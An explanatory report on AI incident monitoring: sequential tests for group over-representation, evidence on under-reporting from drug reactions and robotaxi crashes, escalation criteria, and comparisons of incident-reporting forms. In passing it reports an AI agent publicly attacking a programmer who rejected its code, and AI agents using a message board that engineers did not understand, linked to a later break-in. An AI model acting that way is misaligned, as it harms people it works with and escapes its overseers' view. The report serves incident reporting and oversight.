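An analyst who checks for a pattern every day will eventually find one by chance, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks. They test whether one group of people is over-represented among the reports about a system, given the group's share of the system's users, which is a different question from disproportionality.

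One of their tests works like a series of bets. Suppose young men make up 10% of vaccine recipients, and the analyst wants an alarm if they supply more than twice that share of the reports. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. If the size of the bet is fixed at its maximum, each report from a young man multiplies the stake by 1.8 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. When young men supply exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average, but it grows quickly if they supply half.

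For 29 groups and a 10% overall chance of a false alarm, the alarm goes off when a group's stake reaches 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290, which would take about 31 reports in this example. The published test also adjusts the bet sizes as it goes.

Dai and colleagues tried three such tests on the 2021 VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination. They took each group's share of vaccinations from government data. With the threshold set at twice the expected share, all three tests identified men aged 18 to 29 first, between 22 February and 28 March, after 34 to 69 reports. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May, when regulators extended vaccination to children aged 12 to 15.

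These results are impressive, but the researchers already knew which reaction to look for, though they suggest that early case studies would have pointed an analyst towards myocarditis. They also had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by assuming that the ratio of men to women was the same at every age.

Over-representation shows greater harm only if the group is not much readier to report than everyone else. Dai and colleagues express this as a simple rule. If a group supplies at least β times its share of the reports, and its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most *b* times the average, then

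relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

If a group has 1.75 times as many reports as its share of the population would predict, and at most 25% more reports per case of harm than average, it suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the whole population.

To see what happens when people report differently, they simulated complaints using American mortgage data from 2019. The data covered about 183,000 applicants and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was refusal of a loan to someone with a healthy level of debt. The betting test gave these averages over 100 random orders of the reports:

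| Who complained | Alarm at 1.2 times a group's share | Alarm at 1.8 times a group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 reports; relative risk 1.70 | 16,425 reports; relative risk 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 reports; relative risk 1.65 | 9,977 reports; relative risk 1.89 |
| Mostly refused applicants with poor finances | 403 reports; relative risk 1.65 | 4,629 reports; relative risk 1.76 |

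The test correctly identified groups that had suffered more harm, even when most complaints came from people whom a bank had good reason to refuse. But a modest increase in the threshold made it up to 25 times slower. A faster, approximate test did badly when the threshold was 1.6 and most complaints came from applicants with poor finances. It flagged groups after an average of 271 reports, but their average relative risk was only 1.05. In that simulation, one group's ratio of reports to harm was 2.7 times the average. The rule then guarantees a relative risk of only 1.6 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.6, which is too low to show that the group suffered extra harm.

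Applying the test to AI would require data on who uses a product, and many developers don't know their users' ages or occupations. A bank or hospital that uses AI to make decisions about people would have better records.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, avoid this requirement by tracking changes in what people post over time. They collected 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025, and used software to find recurring topics. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They then ran a sequential test retrospectively, as if the posts were arriving day by day. It detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. Analysts can restart the test whenever a developer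 releases a new model, which helps separate changes between versions from slower trends.

The share of posts on a topic still depends on what people think is worth posting. Posts about programming declined over the three years, perhaps because it had become routine or because programmers had moved to other forums. Emotional engagement, by contrast, featured in at least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release in August 2025, although companionship and social or emotional matters accounted for about 2% of ChatGPT messages by OpenAI's figures. Dai and colleagues take this gap as some evidence of how much the product affects these users. It could also mean that attached users complain more readily than others, and outsiders can't separate the two explanations without OpenAI's usage data.

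## How much goes unreported: drug reactions and automated-vehicle crashes

Statistics can find patterns only in reported cases, and most drug reactions are never reported. Researchers can measure the gap by following patients or reading hospital records to find reactions, then checking how many of them reached the authorities. AI has few measurements of this kind. One comes from California, where companies must report collisions of the automated cars they test on public roads.

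### Estimates for drug reactions

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries. Their methods varied widely, but each study allowed a comparison between the reactions researchers found and the reports authorities received. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

Across that range, the true number of drug reactions varies from about 5.6 times the number reported (if 82% go unreported) to 50 times (if 98% do). An analyst therefore can't correct a count by multiplying it by a standard factor.

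Doctors do not reliably report even serious drug reactions. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious reactions. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

The 2006 figure is still the one usually cited. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* cited it in November 2026. Other studies cover single countries or reactions, and their results vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which the authorities heard about only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian hospital, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

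A legal duty to report drug reactions can achieve little by itself. Swiss health professionals must report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital, but four hospitals sent the regulator an average of only 18 reports a year from 2018 to 2022. In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) searched the same hospitals' diagnosis codes for the second half of 2023. They read 814 patient files and stopped when they had found 200 admissions to report, a limit they had set in advance.

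They estimate that the four hospitals have roughly 500 such admissions a year, so the usual 18 reports would cover less than 4%. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 18 concerned reactions that did not lead to admission. But 56 of the 200 cases were acute poisonings, such as overdoses of sedatives, which some doctors may not think of as drug reactions. Checking a file took a median of one minute, and preparing and sending a report took eight.

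### Why health professionals do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorts the explanations for underreporting in 65 studies from 36 countries.

| Reason | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
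| Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions known | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No form available | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

The first column partly reflects what researchers chose to ask. Few studies mention lack of feedback, but in those that do, it matters to nearly three in ten respondents. Little had changed since the same group's previous review in 2009.

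Training seems to increase reporting. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, found that an education session with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports. The evidence is weak, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to almost 6 times as many reports. If reporting tripled from 6% of reactions, 82% would still go unreported. Shalviri and colleagues could not tell whether fines, payments or a link in the patient's electronic record made any difference. None of the 15 studies they reviewed counted false reports, so those may have increased too.

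### Press reports and official crash reports in California

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether press coverage is a good guide to crashes of automated cars. They took their press data from the AI Incident Database, which had 75 such incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. Incidents entered the record after an average of 170 days. They compared these data with collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Companies must file these reports within ten days and disclose their mileage every year, or face penalties.

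Each month from January 2019 to February 2025, the database gained zero to four incidents and the department received up to 22 reports. Abraham and colleagues checked whether the two counts rose and fell together. They also sorted each month into one of six phases, adapted from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases depend on how high the count is and whether it is rising, and range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

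| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation in the same month (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none) | 0.123 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199, with the press two months behind |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3% |
| Months that would share a phase by chance | 9.7% |
| Kappa | 0.062 |
| Abrupt changes in the official series that also appear in the press series | 2 of 5 |

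Kappa, the measure of agreement used for drug assessors, is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or about 0.06, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, since none of the time-shifted correlations was statistically significant.

The phase comparison is weaker evidence against the press series than it looks. The press series had no incidents in 46 months, so those months were assigned to the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The official series had a collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46 months. In the other 39, they matched about a third of the time, which is still poor. Abraham and colleagues also give the shared period as 85 months, although their dates cover only 74.

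The two series also cover slightly different cars, which may explain part of the disagreement. The press incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while the official reports concern automated cars under test in the state. The comparison therefore can't produce an equivalent of the 94% for drugs, but it shows that a monthly count of news stories is a bad substitute for compulsory reports.

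Abraham and colleagues think experts can learn more from press reports than an algorithm can. They read the stories and identified three turning points for robotaxis in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Their claim is plausible, but they already had the official data, so this wasn't a real test of what a panel could do without it.

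It is also a small series from one unusual field. A few identifiable companies run the cars, and a crash on a public street has witnesses. Usually only the user sees a chatbot's bad advice, and they may not realise that it is bad.

### What the miles add

Suppose a robotaxi company has four crashes in a million miles one year and eight in four million miles the next. Its crash rate has halved, from four to two per million miles, even though it had twice as many crashes.

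Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage data to calculate the rate of press-reported incidents per million miles for the 48 months from December 2020. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month, while the number of incidents stayed almost flat. They conclude that more driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate were not changing, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The rate could also have fallen because journalists lost interest in minor robotaxi crashes.

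Without mileage or a similar measure of use, researchers have to rely on whatever proxies they can find. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight popular tools, and halved each star's weight every two years. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. But stars are only bookmarks, so they don't show how many fake videos anyone made, and they miss people who use commercial apps.

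### Three ways to lose a report

An event can go unreported because nobody notices it, because the criteria exclude it, or because someone who ought to report it stays silent. These losses multiply:

share reported = share noticed × share that meets the criteria × share sent

If people notice half of all events, 40% of those meet the reporting criteria, and people report 30% of the events that qualify, then 6% of all events are reported. Even if people reported every qualifying event they noticed, the total would rise to only 20%.

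*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* found that 55 of 132 health professionals had never reported a reaction. Of these, 43 said they would have done so if they had noticed one. They may have needed help recognising reactions more than a reminder of their duty to report them.

According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), AI developers usually see the dangerous output but not the harm that follows, and they have the least incentive to report it. A victim or a hospital sees the harm but may not know that an AI system was involved. Better criteria won't help if nobody can connect the output to the harm.

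### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues mainly studied the losses that criteria cause. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

- whether AI was a cause
- whether the case is within scope
- whether it is on a short list that always raises the alarm, such as theft of a model's weights
- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
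- how severe the harm is
- whether it spreads across borders
- whether it does irreversible damage that affects other countries
- whether it is a near miss that reveals a wider weakness

They then applied the criteria to ten cases.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Anthropic's Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a network of websites that fed Russian propaganda to chatbots |
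| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed AI's role; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the hacking campaign. Harder cases exposed four weaknesses in how reporting rules are written, including the rules in the AI Act and California's SB 53.

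Incidents can go unreported when developers wait for proof of harm. A developer might see its model help someone make a chemical weapon and never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization's rules require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want a similar list of AI incidents that must always be reported.

Rules also tend to treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might count as moderate harm, but together they did severe harm. EU rules on computer failures already require banks to add up related incidents with the same root cause.

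Thresholds can be impossible to apply or too high to be useful. A developer can't find an "infringement" of fundamental-rights law by searching its logs. California's figures are clear but exclude almost all incidents. The banking rules are somewhere in between, with thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

The last weakness concerns continuous harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Depending on whether that counts as an incident, OpenAI would have to report it constantly or not at all. They propose requiring a report when the rate rises above an agreed level, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. This would need common definitions, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. It would also need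 an outside check on the starting level, because otherwise a developer whose product had always done a lot of harm would have nothing to report as long as the rate stayed steady.

The stress test is useful for finding faults in the rules but provides little evidence of how often they occur. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. Every case was already public, so the test couldn't cover incidents that nobody had noticed. Some verdicts also depended on judgement. The deepfakes and the psychological harm both ended up as "escalate", even though neither reached the required severity in any single category on the team's numerical scale.

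### Compulsory reports and where to set the threshold

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting, which Gailmard and colleagues propose for AI developers, changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The Swiss hospitals also had a legal duty to report, but compliance depended on individual doctors remembering to do so. Compulsory reporting probably works better when it applies to a company that an authority can inspect and fine.

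Companies also exploit gaps in the wording. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in the states that closed the loophole. Vague wording also let carmakers tell the American road-safety regulator that certain faults were not safety defects, and one of them later recalled cars for those same faults.

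Abraham and colleagues suggest a much broader rule that would extend the AI Act's reporting duty to all types of incident, with a trigger such as "any unwanted harm to legal rights". That would cover the moderate harms that California's rule leaves out, but it could also bring in every wrongly rejected job application. Gailmard and colleagues prefer to start narrow for this reason, though they admit their approach could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms. A broad duty makes sense only if minor events need very little paperwork and the authority can sort them quickly. Otherwise it is better to start with a narrow duty, provided someone regularly checks what it misses.

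### Confidential reports, safe harbours and the public

Aviation's confidential system is the usual model for voluntary reporting. NASA removes identifying details from reports, and the aviation regulator involved the industry early in the design. The research group Convergence Analysis (2024) called for a similar body for AI that would accept reports of near misses. By one estimate in Wei and Heim's review, there may be up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

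Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. AI companies might gain influence over a regulator that worked with them as closely as the aviation regulator works with airlines. Few companies joined the railways' copy of the system, and some of them later left because they thought it was ineffective.

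But a confidential reporting system for AI incidents could take reports from individuals, as aviation's does, so it would not need every company to cooperate. With such a system, an engineer at OpenAI who saw the agents' message board in May 2026 could have described it to an outside body without waiting for managers to understand it. The engineer would need protection from the employer as well as from the regulator.

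Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they had been wilfully negligent. They would also reward reporting, for example with access to pooled industry data. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Yet only about a fifth of respondents in García-Abeijon's review gave lawsuits as a reason for not reporting, so legal protection would do little for the larger numbers who lacked time or didn't know how to report. Legal protection may matter more to AI companies, which have lawyers to warn them about the risk of lawsuits. It could also be unfair to victims if it kept them from evidence they needed in court.

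Letting the public report incidents helps capture events that companies never see. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel for reports of harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was. But public reporting also brings in many minor complaints. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the EU's drug database grew after a change in the law, seemingly mainly because of non-serious reports from patients and other non-professionals. Those reports have some value, but a larger database isn't necessarily better at catching serious reactions.

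### The usage data that providers would have to supply

None of these measures would turn a count into a rate. For that, an authority would need regular figures for each version of a model, probably including the following:

| Figure | Why an authority needs it |
|---|---|
| Users and conversations | To calculate harm per use |
| Agents' runs, working hours and outside actions, such as emails or purchases | One agent run can involve thousands of actions, so a count of conversations says little |
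| Broad groups by country, sector and age | To compare similar uses, and to find groups that suffer more harm |
| Share of activity that the provider's monitoring covered | To tell a real increase in incidents from a more thorough search |
| Cases that monitoring flagged, under a common definition | To set a normal level and notice when the rate rises above it |

The same data could help to measure under-reporting. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops by comparing ordinary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that researchers found per 10,000 doses in an active study. For a chatbot, independent reviewers could read a random sample of conversations. If they found four harmful conversations in every 10,000, and the authority received one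 report for every 100,000 conversations, about 2.5% of harmful conversations would be getting reported. Measuring very rare harms would require an enormous sample, and the reviewers would miss any harm that happened after the conversation ended.

Providers have several reasons to resist collecting and publishing usage data. Usage by country and sector would show competitors where a company is growing, and detailed figures might expose a large customer. Reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy even without their names. Publishing the results also risks bad headlines. OpenAI's 500,000 troubled users were about 0.07% of its weekly total, and a company that had never looked for such users would have had no number to publish.

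An authority could reduce some of these problems by keeping the detailed figures confidential and publishing only ranges. It would still lack data on open models that people run on their own computers. California's rule for automated cars is a useful precedent for the large commercial services, because it requires companies that also compete with each other to disclose their mileage every year.

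## The OECD's 29 criteria and other AI report forms

Authorities can combine the reports they receive only if those reports contain the same facts in a compatible form. Drug regulators have the E2B standard for this, while AI has several competing proposals. The OECD published one in February 2025, after the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, approved it. It is meant to work across countries and industries, and to let anyone report an incident.

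### From 88 candidates to 29

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 candidate fields, called criteria, from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the OECD's portal for product recalls.

The form includes all ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources. The OECD team added 19 others that it considered essential, so about two-thirds of the form rests on the team's judgement. Counting sources is not fully neutral either, because three of the four are the OECD's own. The recalls portal also covers products in general, so a criterion specific to AI probably had to appear in all three other sources to be among the ten.

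| Group | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the incident and the report | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 29 | 7 |

The OECD cut 21 of the 25 candidate criteria on data and the model. That makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, but it leaves engineers little technical information.

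The seven mandatory criteria are a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the developer, and the system's name and version are optional, and so is the country, even though it is one of the ten criteria that recur across the sources. Perset and colleagues expect that some authorities will make more of the criteria mandatory.

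### The form filled in for a wrongful arrest

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail after facial recognition wrongly linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. Suppose a researcher reads this account and reports the case.

| Criterion | Mandatory? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Man jailed after false facial-recognition match |
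| Description | Yes | Facial recognition linked a man in Atlanta to a theft in Louisiana. He spent ten days in jail and lost thousands of dollars. |
| AI system's relation to the incident | Yes | Contributing factor; overreliance |
| Submitter | Yes | Researcher with partial knowledge of the case |
| Supporting material | Yes | Link to the OECD's article |
| Severity | Yes | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Yes | Human or fundamental rights; economic |
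| Country | No | United States |
| Quantified harm | No | One person; thousands of dollars |
| Affected group | No | General public |
| Effect on human rights | No | Jailed for someone else's theft |
| AI principles involved | No | Respect for human rights; robustness |
| Industry | No | Public administration |
| Business function | No | Compliance and justice |
| Critical function | No | Public safety |
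| Link to the AI model | No | False match |
| Task of the system | No | Recognition |
| Additional information | No | Investigators cleared him after noticing a mole that told him apart from the suspect |
| Eleven other criteria, including date, system name and version, and developer | No | Blank |

This report meets every requirement but would be hard to match with another. If the man's lawyer reported a false match and a wrongful arrest in the United States, also without a date or a product name, an authority could not be sure that both reports were about him.

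Some entries also depend on who fills in the form. The police might choose "direct cause" and blame the software, while the company that sells it might choose "overreliance" and blame the police. The submitter can choose several answers and explain each, but the form accepts only one submitter. It also allows several answers for severity, so a careless reporter could choose both "hazard" and "disaster".

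### Six forms compared

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposed a list of components for compulsory reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the paper. Sidhu and colleagues added a template in July 2026. Agarwal and Nene (2025) designed a 30-field schema in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. They compared it with the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC repository, relying mainly on the fields they found in those databases in September 2024.

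| | OECD | CSET | AIID | AIAAIC | Sidhu and colleagues | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence | Start and end | Incident date | When it occurred | Start, detection and end | Exact date |
| Uncertain dates | No option | No option | No field | No field | Known, estimated or unknown | No option |
| Place | Country | City, state and country | No field | Country | No field | Location |
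| System name | Optional | In system documents | No field | Yes | Mandatory | Yes |
| System version | Optional, with name | No separate field | No field | No field | Mandatory | Yes |
| Harm types | 7 | 7 | No core field | Internal and external harms | 7 | 8 |
| Severity | 5 levels | 7 factors, no scale | No field | No field | Numbers affected and economic damage | 4 levels |
| Affected people | 8 groups | Details, and whether they were users | Harmed or nearly harmed parties | No field | Description, with users and non-users counted separately | Affected parties |
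| Cause | 6 links between system and incident | Technical and other factors | No core field | "Issues", but no cause field | 8 kinds of factor, plus "unknown" | Cause |
| Near misses | Counted as hazards | Separate type of event | Accepted | Definition includes potential harm | No field | No field |

Only the template from Sidhu and colleagues properly handles uncertain dates. Using it, OpenAI could have reported the July break-in with an estimated start in May, when its agents began using message boards, and a known detection date of 19 July. Agarwal and Nene ask for an exact date, so a reporter who was unsure would have to guess or leave the field blank.

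"End date" is also ambiguous. Dixon and Frase define it as the date of the last known incident, and Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returned to normal. Either date could differ from the day the Atlanta man left jail. Dixon and Frase avoid this confusion by using a separate field for how long the harm lasted.

Sidhu and colleagues also require the model's name and version, without an "unknown" option. Developers can reasonably be expected to supply these, but many victims can't. The OECD article describes a woman who gave €830,000 to scammers who used deepfake videos to pose as Brad Pitt. She could hardly have known which software made the videos. Hugging Face would have had the same problem in July, but both could have completed the OECD's form.

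Dixon and Frase ask for a system card, a model card and a datasheet, which are standard documents about an AI system, its model and its training data. These would help an investigator, but they describe the product rather than the incident. A developer could file them once for each version and cite them in later reports.

The OECD's severity levels run from "hazard" and "serious hazard" through "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster". They combine whether any harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. Dixon and Frase separate the two. Their seven factors include whether the harm is reversible, how many people it affected, and whether those people could refuse or challenge the system's output. The factors describe the Atlanta case more fully than "serious incident" does, but they have no scale, so an official can't use them to decide which of two cases to read first.

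Agarwal and Nene's four severity levels suit power grids and telephone networks, but a wrongful arrest has no obvious place among them. "Critical" means something like a nationwide outage, and "moderate" means something like a regional one.

The forms differ most in how they treat near misses. Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when nobody else is at the junction. They would make reports of near misses compulsory, because a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome, but keep reports of hazards voluntary. The OECD puts both under "hazard", so an authority using its form couldn't apply that rule without reading the descriptions. The template from Sidhu and colleagues is even less suitable for near misses, since the reporter must choose a type of harm.

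### What the forms lack for exchanging reports

Two authorities need matching questions to exchange reports automatically. Their software must also recognise when reports concern the same case, find the latest version, follow links to related reports, interpret coded answers and identify who made each statement.

| Requirement | OECD | CSET | AIID and AIAAIC | Sidhu and colleagues | Agarwal and Nene |
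|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent case number | Absent | Absent | Each has its own | Receiving body assigns one | Incident ID |
| Report versions | Absent | Absent | Not among the listed fields | Initial, follow-up or final, with submission time | Absent |
| Links between reports | Absent | Absent | AIID groups reports by incident | Only between reports in one series | Absent |
| Coded terms | Fixed lists for many fields | Suggested categories | Taxonomies in AIID; categories in AIAAIC | Fixed lists for some fields | Separate taxonomy for infrastructure |
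| Source of each statement | Absent; one submitter per report | Absent; one reporter per report | Published sources, not separate statements | Absent; one reporter per report | Absent; one submitter per report |

The OECD describes its framework as a data format, but it meets only one of the five requirements. The OECD's monitor gives each incident an ID number, but the 29 criteria don't include that number, so it could be lost when a report is sent to another authority.

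The template from Sidhu and colleagues comes closest to a shared case number. The receiving body gives the first report an ID, and the reporter cites it in every follow-up. But if OpenAI reported one event to both the EU and California, each authority would issue its own ID, and the template has no field for the other authority's ID. E2B solves this with a worldwide case number that every later sender must keep. Agarwal and Nene include an incident ID but don't specify who assigns it.

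None of the four proposed forms has a way to mark a report as a duplicate of another organisation's, or an incident as a recurrence of an earlier failure. They also have no place for an outside investigator's view of the cause alongside the company's. The "known, estimated or unknown" labels from Sidhu and colleagues show how sure the reporter is, but not where the information came from.

The OECD form's strongest point is its use of coded terms, though this is incomplete. It uses an existing international classification for industries, which statisticians can match with other data. Most of its other lists contain words without codes. The form also has no field for the version of a list, whereas E2B requires the version of MedDRA used. If the OECD later split "economic/property" harm in two, analysts would have to work out from the date which list a reporter had used.

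Machine-readable files alone don't solve these problems. Agarwal and Nene found in 2024 that the AI Incident Database offered weekly downloads in three formats and AIAAIC offered a spreadsheet, but most of the two databases' fields did not correspond. Even matching the fields took judgement. In one paper they counted a description as common to both databases, but in another they recorded AIAAIC as having no incident summary.

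### Several taxonomies, conflicting definitions

A taxonomy sorts incidents into categories. The same incident can be classified under several taxonomies, and a lawyer, an engineer and a policymaker might each want a different one. CSET's harm taxonomy would classify the Atlanta case by what happened to the man. Another, called Goals, Methods and Failures, would record that the system's goal was face recognition, which technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. A third, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts cases by whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and when it happened.

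Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions are more serious than conflicting taxonomies, because a definition determines who must report what. Someone can apply a new taxonomy years later if a database keeps a good description of the incident, but there may be no report to classify if a definition excluded the event.

Databases that define AI incidents differently also produce totals that cannot be compared. AIAAIC lists smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, but Agarwal and Nene do not consider this an AI incident because no AI application caused the smog. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data qualifies. A case can be made for including both under the OECD's current definition, which covers the development of AI, environmental harm and breaches of intellectual property law. An analyst could count these cases or leave them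 out, but should do the same for every country.

Taxonomies can also share a common base. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* offers a framework that users can adapt. CSET's own adaptation for the AI Incident Database documents every change, so readers can trace a category back to the original framework and compare it with other adaptations. An AI authority could add its own categories in the same way, as long as each belonged to a broader category that all authorities used.

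### How consistently people apply the categories

A shared taxonomy is of limited use if two people classify the same incident differently. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, others reviewed their work, and CSET then checked a random selection again. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports more than 200 incidents classified with its framework. This process is careful but slow, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any one taxonomy to the whole database.

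Researchers also need two people to classify each incident independently so that they can calculate kappa, the measure of agreement used for drug assessors. The simple percentage of agreement would be misleading for rare harms. If two annotators each marked 5% of incidents as environmental harm at random, they would still agree on about 90% of incidents, because both would usually leave the box empty. An authority should therefore publish kappa for each category. It should also keep both original answers, since a reviewed entry may not show that the annotators disagreed.

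Classification appears to vary. Agarwal and Nene examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and thought three might not count as AI incidents, depending on the definition. They attribute such problems partly to differences in reviewers' knowledge and biases. Six entries are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the disagreement was about whether to include a case, not which harm category it belonged in. Authorities could also measure how consistently language models classify incidents, using cases that two people had already classified.

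The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy also lets an annotator mark a label as "known" or "potential". In the Atlanta case, "face recognition" would be known, but biased training data would be only a potential cause. Two annotators who differ only in how sure they are would then not appear to disagree about the cause.

### Short forms and long forms

The main argument for a short form is that more people will complete it. Dixon and Frase expect simple, adaptable categories to encourage reporting. They would give companies the full list of components but ask the public for little more than a description, the AI system involved and the circumstances. This fits the evidence from medicine, where many health professionals said they didn't report because they lacked time or didn't know how.

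Sidhu and colleagues point out that a reporter may not know how many people an incident harmed or whether the damage can be repaired. If the first report requires these answers, reporters will delay it or guess.

Long forms are better for finding causes. Ezell and colleagues argue that existing reporting processes don't collect enough information, such as the user's instructions, to explain failures of AI agents. The OECD's form has optional fields for an agent's autonomy, its interaction with other AI systems and the steps to reproduce the incident, but none specifically for logs, permissions or tool calls. An investigator could learn from the form that a hospital's AI assistant had leaked files, but probably couldn't work out why it happened.

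Making a field optional also has a drawback, because many reporters will skip it. Missing dates made it harder to assess the drug reports that Heckmann and colleagues studied, and the OECD's form could lead to the same problem because its only date field is optional. A required date field that accepts "estimated" or "unknown" would add a few seconds of work.

The OECD requires seven answers, while the template from Sidhu and colleagues requires 17, one of which the system fills in automatically. Their first report takes less work than that number suggests, because they intend it to be approximate and leave detailed technical information for follow-ups. This staged approach seems better than choosing one length for everyone. The requirements should also depend on who is reporting, because a man in a jail cell can't look up the exact version of a model the way its developer can.

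### India's standard and the use of the OECD's framework

Agarwal works at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, and the schema he designed with Nene is closely related to an Indian standard, TEC 57090:2025. The Government of India (2026) gave the standard official status on 17 April 2026. It covers the schema and taxonomy of an AI incident database for telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes the earlier draft, which asked for the AI application, cause, location, affected sector and severity, all of which are fields in Agarwal and Nene's schema.

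India planned to extend the standard to other sectors and promote it through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* outlines a related draft, and Agarwal is one of its editors. The draft is meant to let cable companies and regulators exchange machine-readable reports and to be compatible with the OECD's guidelines. According to the ITU (2026), India was still proposing changes to the draft in June.

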